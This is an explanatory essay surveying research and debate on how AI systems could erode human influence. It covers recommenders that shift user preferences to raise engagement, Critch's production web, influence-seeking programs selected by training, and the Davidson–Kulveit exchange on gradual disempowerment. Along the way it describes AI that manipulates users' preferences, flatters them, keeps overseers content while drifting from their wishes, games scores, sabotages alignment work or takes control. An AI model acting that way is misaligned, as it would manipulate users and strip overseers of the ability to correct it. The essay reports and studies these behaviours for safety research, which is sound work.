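Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would change users' preferences. They simulated users and represented each preference as a direction on a circle. The users started with similar preferences and gradually adopted ones that they expected the recommender to satisfy. In two regions of the circle, users chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage. One recommender maximised immediate engagement,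 and another learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to maximise total engagement over a longer period.

To judge whether the resulting changes were a problem, Carroll and colleagues compared them with two "safe shifts". One assumes that the user's initial preferences never change. The other, the "natural shift", uses the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations. The researchers then asked how much users would have valued the same content if their preferences had followed each safe shift. Finally, they trained a penalised recommender that gave equal weight to these two values and to the value under the users' actual preferences.

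| Recommender | Value under actual preferences | Under initial preferences | Under natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one, but its content had no value when judged by the preferences users had started with. It had moved most users into one small region of the circle. The short-horizon recommender moved users the same way, but less.

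The penalty largely prevented this, but it also reduced engagement by about 30%, although Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. The penalised recommender got less engagement than even the short-horizon one, so a company that earns its revenue from engagement would have a strong reason not to use the penalty.

A real company also can't observe its users' preferences, so Carroll and colleagues trained a second model to infer them from past choices. They used this model both to train recommenders and to predict their effects. It correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but it estimated the value of the unpenalised recommender's content under natural preferences at 1.48, when the true figure was −1.83. A company that relied on this estimate would have thought its users were getting something worthwhile.

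### Compared with what?

The natural shift is a questionable baseline. Someone who receives random recommendations is still using a recommender, and in the simulation their preferences also drifted, in roughly the opposite direction. Carroll and colleagues wanted to approximate a person who could see all the available content and choose freely, but nobody can collect data on such a person.

Better data wouldn't remove the difficulty. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, assume that we know exactly what a person would want in every state of mind and how each state leads to the next. In one of their examples, a recommender can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He would rate them −100 at first, but seeing them would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who would rate them +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives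 them, converting him becomes worthwhile from the third round. Before the conversion, Bob would want the system never to show him such content, but afterwards he would want it to do so always.

The mathematical structure of Bob's case alone may not tell us whose preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same structure can make the influence seem desirable. The same numbers could describe a child who hates piano practice until she can play. Favoring Bob's original preferences because the others result from manipulation may therefore depend on details that the numbers don't capture.

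Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, each of which has a serious flaw. A system that serves only a person's initial preferences may prevent them from ever changing their mind, and can also make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a character named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate it if he became one. An assistant devoted to his original ambition would keep encouraging him to write. A system that serves only a person's final preferences is instead rewarded for turning them into someone who approves of whatever it did. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings resembles this last objective.

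Natural preferences can also be a poor guide, because a person's views may develop badly without the system. Tutors and therapy chatbots are meant to improve on what would otherwise have happened. An assistant guided by Derek's natural preferences would still push him into poetry, since he would have kept his ambition without it.

The most cautious objective in the comparison allows a system to act only if every version of the person would be at least as well off as if the system did nothing. In Bob's case, this rules out showing him anything that either version of him would object to, so the system can only do nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept this kind of caution or decide which influences are legitimate. They don't think this makes helpful systems impossible, because people help one another without a theory that settles that question.

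Researchers can measure how a recommender changes people relative to a stated alternative, such as a random or chronological feed. But whether the change is harmful depends partly on how they judge the alternative, so two researchers with the same data could reasonably disagree.

### Short horizons and real users

These recommender experiments, from 2020 to 2022, all used simulated users. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that they had chosen a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that real settings might not have this property. Recommenders have also traditionally been built to satisfy users' current desires, so most of them may have had little opportunity to learn a strategy whose benefits come months later.

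The short horizon helps protect users, because a system can't learn a form of influence that takes twenty steps if its training covers only ten. Even a horizon long enough for the system to change someone may be too short for it to regain the clicks it gave up to do so. But companies have been moving away from short horizons. By 2022, YouTube and Meta were among those working on recommenders that use reinforcement learning to increase long-term engagement.

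Some harmful influence also works best over a short horizon. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click immediately but makes users trust later recommendations less. A system that looks only one step ahead will always choose it, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. A short horizon also doesn't prevent side effects like those of the news site's model, which doesn't look ahead at all.

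Researchers were already studying real users before these simulations, through experiments and records of past interactions. But what people choose doesn't directly show what they have come to want. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) reports an experiment at Netflix that divided users into eight groups of about a million each. For five weeks, Netflix showed each group more of one kind of title, such as television series, in place of randomly selected titles of other kinds. The experiment was designed to test a model of how recommendations redirect viewing, not whether viewers' tastes stay changed once the recommendations return to normal.

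*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a large randomised field experiment, provides more direct evidence of a feedback loop. A platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. Users behaved differently during the campaign, and the recommender learned from that behaviour and changed the mix of categories in their feeds. Engagement remained different after the campaign ended. The paper describes the campaign as having backfired, because it made the platform more engaging, which was not its purpose. It also argues that the pattern of which categories changed and which users responded fits an adapting recommender better than persuasion or novelty alone.

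As the news site example would lead us to expect, the system changed what people did, learned from the result, and carried the change forward. But the experiment doesn't show that the recommender had learned to change people in order to raise its score, or that their preferences changed. The researchers suggest that similar campaigns could help platforms discover tastes that users already have, and some of the lasting engagement may have come from people seeing things they would have liked all along.

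## The case that competition and delegation are enough

A recommender mostly affects its own users, who can usually leave. But some AI researchers think people could lose control of an economy even if no single system had much influence. Firms would hand decisions to software one at a time because software is cheaper and faster than people, and a firm that refused would lose business to its rivals. Each firm would have a sensible reason to delegate, even if nobody wanted the combined result.

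### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It begins with "management assistants", software that analyzes a company's cash flow and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff without them. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes even replaces the chief executive.

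Automated companies can make deals with one another faster than with companies run by people, so they increasingly trade among themselves. Firms in materials, construction, property and utilities join with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually this group, which Critch calls the production web, can operate without outside suppliers. Within a few years, machines replace nearly all of its human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

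Most people still benefit at this stage, because the web sells them plenty of cheap goods. This also makes the web hard to stop, since competition law targets harm to consumers and there is little of it. Regulators lose the paper trail when the companies abandon human-run banks for digital currencies, and even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs, and the factories are well defended. The companies no longer need to please anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to survive.

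Critch then changes the details, but the ending stays the same. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries either do the same or fall behind.

He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue regardless of which agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member not to come.

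Competition keeps the production web going, because customers and investors move to whichever firm produces more quickly. Fixing or shutting down one company's AI would therefore achieve little if a rival took its place. Critch recommends building AI systems that avoid marginalising people and reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level. He adds that some robust processes are beneficial, and that competition over safety standards has sometimes raised them.

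Critch wrote every version himself, so their shared ending illustrates robustness but isn't evidence that a real economy would behave this way. Besides competition, the story depends on the companies having objectives that turn out not to include human survival. These objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" that training shaped in the early days of the boom.

### Selection for influence

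In the second part of *What failure looks like*, Christiano argues that anything that tends to expand its own influence can come to dominate a large system, unless competitors or deliberate suppression hold it back. His examples include organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. A small advantage is enough if it lasts. If one kind of purchasing program handles 1% of an industry's orders, and its orders grow 10% faster each year than those of other programs, it will handle about half after 48 years.

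Machine learning involves a similar kind of selection, in which developers try a huge number of possible programs and keep those that score well. A program that sought influence for its own purposes would also score well, because performing well would lead people to give it more work. Developers could not distinguish it by score alone from a program that was simply doing its job.

Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such programs. They could be common, because influence is useful for many goals. But developers improve programs gradually, so a program might do roughly what they want before it is sophisticated enough to seek influence this way.

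He thinks the same selection could happen across an economy, with engineers adjusting automated companies by hand. For example, a purchasing program that kept its records in a format no other software could read would be expensive to replace. It might survive a budget cut that removed a better program, even if nobody designed the format for that purpose and the program had no goals of its own. Krueger and colleagues' outer loop had a similar effect when it copied the most successful learners.

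Companies and governments could try to detect and remove such programs. Christiano doubts that this would work for long, because whoever does the checking has to understand more than the program does. If people can't, they will need AI to do the checking, and that AI will have gone through the same kind of selection. He imagines military leaders giving an order and finding that their automated forces ignore it. In an interview with AXRP (2021), an AI safety podcast, he compared mass delegation to hiring 100 billion employees who together would be much more powerful than humans, and said that people would eventually be unable to reverse the change.

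### Six claims about human influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, add an explanation of why institutions serve people in the first place. Their argument has six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures shape our future and currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems depend on human work and thought.
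3. If AI reduces this dependence, people will have less influence of both kinds, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards behaviour that harms people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. Problems in one system can make the others worse, as when a company uses its wealth to change the laws that govern it.
6. If the systems drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may not even survive.

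Kulveit and colleagues call the deliberate acts "explicit control" and the effect of dependence "implicit alignment". A voter who helps to remove a health minister exercises explicit control. But any minister also needs nurses to come to work, which limits how badly the government can treat them even between elections. Some explicit control relies on this dependence too, since a strike works only if the employer can't easily replace the strikers.

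Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues report that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and that about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. If AI did the work instead, most people would lose their main income unless they owned enough capital or the government supported them. Employers would have strong reasons to switch, since they can copy software cheaply and don't have to pay it a minimum wage. Students might also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make firms more dependent on AI. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would not show that workers were safe.

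Ideas have always needed people to spread them. An idea that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a successful idea could be. That limit would weaken if AI systems could write, select and pass on ideas without people. Kulveit and colleagues' early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. The harm was small, and people did most of the spreading.

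Governments depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as the soldiers, police and officials who carry out orders and sometimes refuse to. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which get their income from oil or similar sources and can be less responsive to their citizens. A state that taxed AI companies and used automated police might be in the same position. It could still hold elections, but politicians might rely on AI to advise on, draft and interpret laws.

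Advice can become a form of control even when a human signs every decision. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues from a formal model that a system that can only talk effectively makes the decisions as its user stops second-guessing it. A pre-launch check that no single answer could do much harm would miss this, because the user's trust changes after launch.

### Losing a share and losing a livelihood

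Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what happens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have more ways than before to make and share art but remain marginal within modern states. In the absolute case, people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy, perhaps because automated firms outbid them for land and energy.

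The relative case doesn't require anyone to become poorer. Suppose households spend 70 units a year and automated firms spend 30 on expanding their own operations. If household spending grows by 3% a year and the firms' spending grows by 15%, both of which are invented rates, the result is:

| Year | Household spending | Automated firms' spending | Households' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
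| 10 | 94 | 121 | 44% |
| 20 | 126 | 491 | 20% |
| 30 | 170 | 1,986 | 8% |

After thirty years, households buy more than twice as much as before, but firms have much less reason to care what they want.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reaches a similar result with an economic model. If AI systems respect human property rights over physical capital, a human economy and an AI economy may grow side by side. The human economy's share of the total gradually vanishes, although inequality within it may be fairly limited. In this model, property rights largely keep relative disempowerment from becoming absolute. They would give less protection if the state that enforced them no longer needed its citizens.

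Neither kind has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that dependence on AI doesn't have to lead to disempowerment, and that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose every realistic way to regain their influence.

### From one purchasing decision to a whole economy

In a hypothetical example, a supermarket chain lets an AI agent choose its suppliers. At first, employees approve every order. The agent can compare thousands of offers overnight, so costs fall and the chain cuts its prices. Its rivals then have to find similar savings, and most buy agents too. Suppliers start using selling agents because a buying agent won't wait through the weekend for a reply.

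Employees who check each order are now the slowest part of the process. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models this as a gap between the cost of automating a task, which keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, and the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time. As the gap widens, firms can cheaply automate more and more tasks that they can't afford to check.

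The number of people competent to check the agent's work may also shrink. Experienced buyers learned by placing routine orders, which the agent now places. Buyers who write down what they know help train their own replacements. Using a second AI to check the first can give false confidence, because both may miss the same errors. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats how many AI agents a human expert can reliably oversee as an open question.

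A supermarket may stop checking its orders even if its managers see the danger. Suppose each of two chains would save £2 million by not checking, but would do £3 million of damage, shared equally, to the supplier records that both rely on. If both chains check, neither gains or loses. If only one stops, it gains £0.5 million and its rival loses £1.5 million. If both stop, each loses £1 million. Each chain is better off not checking whatever the other does, so both stop and end up worse off than if both had checked.

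This is a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) argues that individually sensible delegation can lock a society into such a dilemma and worsen its shared standards of knowledge. Hila adds that professional norms and institutional rules can prevent this by committing people to checking. In the example, a fine of more than £0.5 million for skipping the checks would be enough.

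Shoppers still have some control at this stage. If the agents buy bad food, shoppers will go to other stores and the chain will lose money. Their control weakens only if firms come to earn most of their revenue from other automated firms, which buy products such as energy, robots and computing equipment. Shoppers would then be minor customers, as in the last row of the table, and suppliers might switch from fresh fruit to something that data centres need.

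This last step is the hardest to justify. Firms already buy a great deal from one another, but usually because a consumer will eventually pay for the result. Automated firms could keep expanding without consumers only if they kept reinvesting their profits, and human shareholders could demand dividends instead. Kulveit and colleagues reply that owners may delegate investment decisions too, and that some AI systems may effectively own themselves. They also cite the English landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

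*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) offers some formal support for the idea of a separate machine economy. In its model of trade, agents more powerful than the humans and weaker AI systems around them bring no economic benefit to either group in any equilibrium. This resembles the production web after it has stopped serving people. But the lack of benefit doesn't establish that the machines would do harm by taking the resources people live on.

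### Why noticing might not be enough

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who saw this happening and agreed to stop it would have to use institutions under the same pressure. Voters might ask the state to protect jobs, but companies that profited from automation could spend some of those profits on lobbying and advertising against such protections. If the companies won, they would have more money for the next campaign.

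A successful remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they then depend for money on a state that no longer needs their taxes. If the state restricts AI-generated media, it gains more power over what citizens can read. Giving voters more direct power over the state would make it more vulnerable to whatever influences them.

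Countries also compete with one another. Christiano expects that some might slow down, but they would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that limits on AI would need international coordination, and that companies would have more reason to evade limits that sacrificed more value.

People may become less able to notice what they are losing. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that people can tell when they have lost a job, but that a change in culture also changes the values they would use to judge it, so they might see only that they now want different things. Sahoo doesn't test this claim, and it would be hard to test, because a population that had lost its old values without noticing might look just like one that had changed its mind for good reasons.

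These answers show why coordination could fail, but they don't show that it must. Laws against child labour also imposed costs on the firms that obeyed them, and many countries passed them anyway. Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still intervene, though they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### What has happened so far

Firms already delegate some decisions about recommendations, trading and logistics to software. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people still make most economic decisions, and that labour's share of US GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. The production web's self-sufficient companies, AI that can replace people at nearly all cognitive work, and states that can function without their citizens are all still forecasts. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios also tend to assume uninterrupted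 technological progress.

The idea that states serve people because they need them rests on mixed historical evidence. A member of Kulveit's team discusses Norway in the *gradual disempowerment monthly roundup*, a collection of warning signs from autumn 2025. Norway is still a democracy even though its oil fund, worth about $2 trillion, pays for around a quarter of government spending. A bestselling Norwegian book argues that the money has harmed society, but the roundup draws no firm lesson from it. Norway's democracy is older than its oil wealth, which suggests that good institutions can outlast some of the dependence on citizens that helped create them.

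The roundup's other examples are closer to the mechanism. Albania appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister, hoping it would gradually take over public procurement and reduce corruption. AI interests were spending about $100 million on political lobbying, which the roundup treats as economic power turning into political power through ordinary human self-interest. It also describes chatbot personas that spread by getting users to post text online, where other chatbots can pick it up. That would be selection for influence, although the number of people affected is unclear.

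One of the few experiments on delegation found that it helped buyers. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, asked participants to act as competing firms and let some of them hand their pricing to a self-learning algorithm. Participants delegated more when they could override the algorithm. Despite the algorithm's tendency to collude, prices were lower than when people set all the prices themselves. The experiment didn't test what happens after years of delegation, when firms may no longer employ anyone who could set the prices.

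Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, judgements or actions. However, users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to others, so training a chatbot on approval alone might make the problem worse. The study measured risks to individuals within single conversations, while Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with people's influence over institutions. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the two are linked, because people working with AI may outcompete those working alone. If AI-assisted work reflects people's values less faithfully, the economy's output will also reflect them less faithfully as such work spreads, even with a human in every job.

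## The case that losing control takes misaligned AI or people seeking power

Some researchers think that if every buying agent, pricing program and automated chief executive did what its owner wanted, people would stay in control however much work they delegated. In their view, competition can determine who does the work, but humanity loses control of the results only if the AI is misaligned. If it isn't, they think the main danger is that a few people end up with most of the power.

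### Where the profits go

Critics raised this objection in the discussion under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the post that introduced the production web. They argued that an automated firm that served its shareholders would look much like the firms in Critch's story. It might reinvest most of its earnings, but it would do so for its owners' benefit and eventually pay them or spend the money as they asked. They asked when such a firm would use its resources against its shareholders. If oxygen or farmland were running out, its AI should work as hard to secure those as to secure electricity for its factories. The AI could also tell the board what was likely to happen.

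Critch replied that the directors might stop asking. In his scenario, the automated chief executive at first meets the directors regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to make decisions without consulting them. It warns that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every company's board wishes the others would stop, but the boards never reach an agreement. Critch also treats alignment as a matter of degree. If each of a million decisions preserved 99.99% of what the directors cared about, and the losses compounded, almost nothing would be left.

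The critics answered that this chief executive is a standard example of misalignment, because it keeps the directors happy from day to day while drifting from what they want. On that reading, competition explains why firms tolerate misaligned AI, but the misalignment causes the harm. Christiano's forecast also assumes that alignment fails.

The objection is weaker when a firm tries to raise its share price rather than serve its shareholders' interests. As another participant noted, a company can raise its share price by polluting the town where some of its shareholders live. The objection also doesn't cover people who own no shares.

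### Income without wages

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, makes a similar case against Kulveit and colleagues' whole argument, though he spent only a couple of days on his notes and calls them "very rough". He accepts that people would stop earning wages. But he argues that humans would still own the factories, land and computer chips by default, so they would receive the income and could have AI invest it for them.

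If AI systems earned wages too, Davidson expects competition to push those wages down to roughly the cost of the computing power the systems run on, because firms can quickly build more of it. The systems would then have little left to save or spend. Governments could also tax the systems' earnings at more than 50% and give the money to people. He agrees that this could leave a small fraction of humans with most of the wealth.

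In a reply to Davidson's post, Kulveit argued that nominal ownership may not bring control. For example, Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and its predecessors collected customs from about the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in these taxes and could spend the proceeds, but now he has very little say. Kulveit also expects investors to have trouble holding a representative share of such a fast-changing economy. Both property and taxation depend on the state, so people without wages would rely on it more.

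Davidson asked why people would rely on the state more, given that property already depends on it completely. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Davidson's notes contain a partial remedy. The state could use taxes on AI to give everyone capital that they must invest, and let them spend only the returns. People would then not need a government payment each year, but they would still need the state to protect their property.

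David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that this protection would last. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 podcast episode *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)* covers how property rights could erode without a sudden takeover. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice group, he described people who live on state payments and campaign full-time for larger ones. The same resources might support millions of more sympathetic virtual beings, so keeping a "legacy human" could come to seem irresponsible.

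People who replied also noted that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. But the same rules would probably stop most AI systems from investing too. Davidson concluded that such restrictions favour the humans who can invest, which fits his prediction that wealth would become concentrated.

### Who shapes demand

AI will probably produce most of what people read and watch, but Davidson expects human customers to keep it within limits. People have strong instincts not to die, so those with money are unlikely to pay for a culture that promotes human extinction. Some will get hooked on content that harms them, as he thinks already happens on TikTok, but others will see them doing badly and copy the people who are flourishing instead. He doesn't consider this argument conclusive.

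Kulveit objected that the argument treats people's preferences as given, when culture largely creates them. Whoever produces most of the culture would then help decide what customers want. He gave the example of people in India and Pakistan who run anonymous Twitter accounts that influence the political opinions of Americans more than ten million times richer than they are.

Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems that produce culture. That may not help much if the owners only want revenue. In Carroll and colleagues' simulations, a recommender increased engagement by changing what its users wanted, so a company could profit from doing the same without caring which beliefs it spread.

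Another commenter was more hopeful. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire despite his hostility to it, because few writers were as witty. AI could make witty writing easy to produce, so groups with only 1% of the money might produce content about as engaging as everyone else's, and audiences could choose on other grounds. This would protect people only if they tended to prefer content that was good for them.

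### Leaders with truthful advisers

Davidson accepts that a state might neglect its citizens once it no longer needed their work, but he doubts that its leaders would lose power too. He counts only a few dozen people in control of the leading countries and AI companies. If alignment worked, these people could have truthful advisers far more intelligent than themselves, who would warn them of what was coming. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier.

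The two supermarket chains in the previous section illustrate why. Each gained by skipping its checks, whatever the other did. If they faced the same choice every month, a chain that stopped checking would gain £0.5 million at first but lose £1 million a month once its rival stopped too. Both would do better to keep checking if they cared enough about later months and could see what the other was doing.

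But leaders might ignore the warnings. One respondent asked why politicians today so often appoint or listen to bad advisers. The researcher Steve Byrnes calls this pattern "conservation of wisdom", meaning that an AI that gives unwise people what they want won't necessarily make them wiser. A leader might also understand the warning and still accept a bargain that makes him rich and powerful for a hundred years before his AI takes over. If enough rivals made such bargains, others might have to do the same to keep up. Davidson conceded that advisers are more likely to give too little warning when the danger is a much poorer future rather than everyone's death.

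Duvenaud goes further, conceding that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might be enough, because it could help them escape the kind of trap the supermarkets face. But he still thinks races to the bottom will be hard to avoid, because competition operates on so many levels.

Kulveit also questions whether a few dozen people control a superpower or a large company. The person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they direct it, and Kulveit expects the institution's AI to serve it too. If the US government's AI served the government as a whole, officials might end up approving whatever the AI proposed. If it served the president personally, the country would be moving towards dictatorship, and citizens and the rest of the state would resist.

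Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal aim of protecting its people. Kulveit had cited the British king, in whose name the government does many things he doesn't decide. But as another commenter replied, British kings didn't lose their power through slow, peaceful drift. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II was overthrown. This looks more like a violent AI takeover followed by other countries' surrender.

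### Time to respond

Davidson thinks that if people lost influence gradually, the slow pace would itself protect them. By the time a coup or a sudden AI takeover became obvious, it might be too late to stop, so people need to prepare now. They would understand a gradual loss of influence much better once it had begun, and could use AI to help them respond. He therefore suggests leaving most of the work on gradual loss until later.

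This assumes that people who notice a problem will be able to act. Facebook learned within months that many users disliked the results of its 2018 ranking change, but took years to correct them. Kulveit and colleagues expect longer delays when the institutions that would have to act are losing their reasons to serve people. Davidson answers that if everyone stood to lose everything, everyone would have an enormous incentive to fix the problem.

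### What "aligned" covers

The two sides sometimes mean different things by alignment. By Kulveit's fairly ordinary standard, an aligned AI "does what the developer wants and approves" and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't terrible. He thinks gradual disempowerment could happen even if every system met this standard, but agrees that it couldn't if "aligned" meant something much stronger, such as carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection.

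Davidson disagrees with Kulveit even on Kulveit's standard, so settling the definition wouldn't settle the dispute. If AI resolved conflicts about as well as a fairly competent human, Davidson would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. He is less sure about a system that resolved them badly and hid it.

He also objects to treating every transfer of decisions to AI as a loss. He argues that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so refusing to hand over control to a better-motivated and more capable system could be a grave mistake. He compares keeping humans in control to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. The analogy assumes that the adult acts for the child, and Kulveit asks whom a government's AI would act for.

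### A single cost or a continuing one

A defender of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* imagined two competing teams of humans and AI. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B asks for the same, but insists that its humans stay in charge. The defender expected Team A to win and its humans to lose control.

A sceptic replied that B's AI could pursue power exactly as A's does and still let its humans decide how to use the results. Keeping those humans alive would take very few resources. With aligned AI, B should therefore have almost an even chance of winning.

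Without a solution to alignment, B would do worse. The sceptic supposed that B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, and that it stops for a month to work on alignment. B then has a one-in-three chance of staying in front, because it must have started more than a month ahead. If the month's work has a 50% chance of success, B's chance of winning with its humans in charge is one in six. That is much worse than one in two, but B loses the month only once.

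If keeping humans in charge continually weakened B relative to its rival, B would eventually lose nearly all its relative power. A team that gives up 5% of its power once keeps 95%. If it instead lost 5% relative to its rival every year, it would have about 8% of its original relative power after fifty years. Neither side has measured how much power a team would lose by keeping humans in charge. With Critch's boards the loss would recur, because each meeting takes time that a rival could use.

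Davidson has another reason to expect the problem to be temporary. Gradual disempowerment is most distinctive when AI is misaligned enough to serve people badly, but not enough to seek power. He doubts that this middle state would last, because he expects companies to ask millions of superintelligent systems to improve alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a person. At that speed, each system would do over three centuries of thinking in three years.

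If these systems were aligned enough to make progress, they could build better-aligned successors, which would make more progress. If they weren't, they might sabotage the work, and then the danger would be AI seeking power. They might also earn good scores without trying to solve the problem. Davidson thinks people would probably notice this, because systems that weren't seeking power would have no reason to stop anyone from improving the checks.

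He admits that the middle state might persist anyway. It may be very hard to specify what people would want, and harder still as AI takes on more complex work. Aligned systems might also remain more expensive or less capable. One reply predicts severe trade-offs between safety and performance, which could lead firms that know how to align their AI to choose not to.

### Davidson's case for the other side

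Davidson also tried to write the best version of the argument he was criticising. In his scenario, there are about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms that adapt AI for particular customers. The AI doesn't seek power, but it is somewhat misaligned. To compete, people have to use systems that give them a tiny amount of value and divert more than 99% to the systems' own goals.

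People who gain from this adopt beliefs that justify it. Some decide that AI deserves to inherit the future, and others stop caring what happens in twenty years. They avoid AI that disagrees with them, so companies sell AI that flatters them. Those who object tend to use less AI and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks.

There are hundreds of leaders, and they mistrust one another. Before one country's AI can rely on another's promise, it needs to inspect the other's code and training data, but neither country will let an AI it hasn't verified do that. Nobody is about to die, so the leaders' selfish reasons to reach a deal are fairly weak.

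In a second version, researchers have solved alignment. Companies could make their AI truthful, but flattering AI sells better, and the companies gradually convince themselves that their products are honest, so nobody gets a clear warning. The few people who still use truthful AI keep their share of the world's wealth, but that share is less than 1%, and they lose any vote on how to use the rest.

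Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he still didn't think the threat was large. AI will have to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that honesty may carry over to questions they can't check. A company's employees would also have good reasons to want truthful AI. However, Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them, which suggests that the commercial pressure Davidson describes is real.

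He also doubts that culture would change so radically, because big changes often happen as older generations die, and he expects people to live much longer. One reply was that old people usually lose most of their influence when they stop working, well before they die. The same could happen to nearly everyone if AI did the work.

### Most people or everyone

Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. In 2021, by contrast, Critch saw a 10% or greater chance this century that competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power. These are personal judgements about different sets of outcomes, so they can't be compared directly.

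Both sides accept that most people could lose their influence without anyone planning it. Davidson agrees that market competition and cultural change could cause this while the people who own capital and control AI let it happen. He expects some of those people to stay in charge if their AI is aligned, because they would have the money, advice and motive to protect themselves. Kulveit and his co-authors think that even they could end up like the British king, with little real power over a state that still acts in their name.

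## The case that slow adoption and correction limit AI's influence

Kulveit and Davidson disagree about who would control an economy in which AI does most of the work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think such an economy is decades away at the earliest, and that people will have many chances to change course before then. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity and the internet, whose profound effects took decades to appear.

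### From a new model to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages that people often conflate. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product or application. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use the product, and diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and firms, laws and habits change to accommodate it. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives the example of language models, which led to AI code editors. Some individuals now use these editors to make simple apps, and he suggests that people might eventually have software tailored to each of them.

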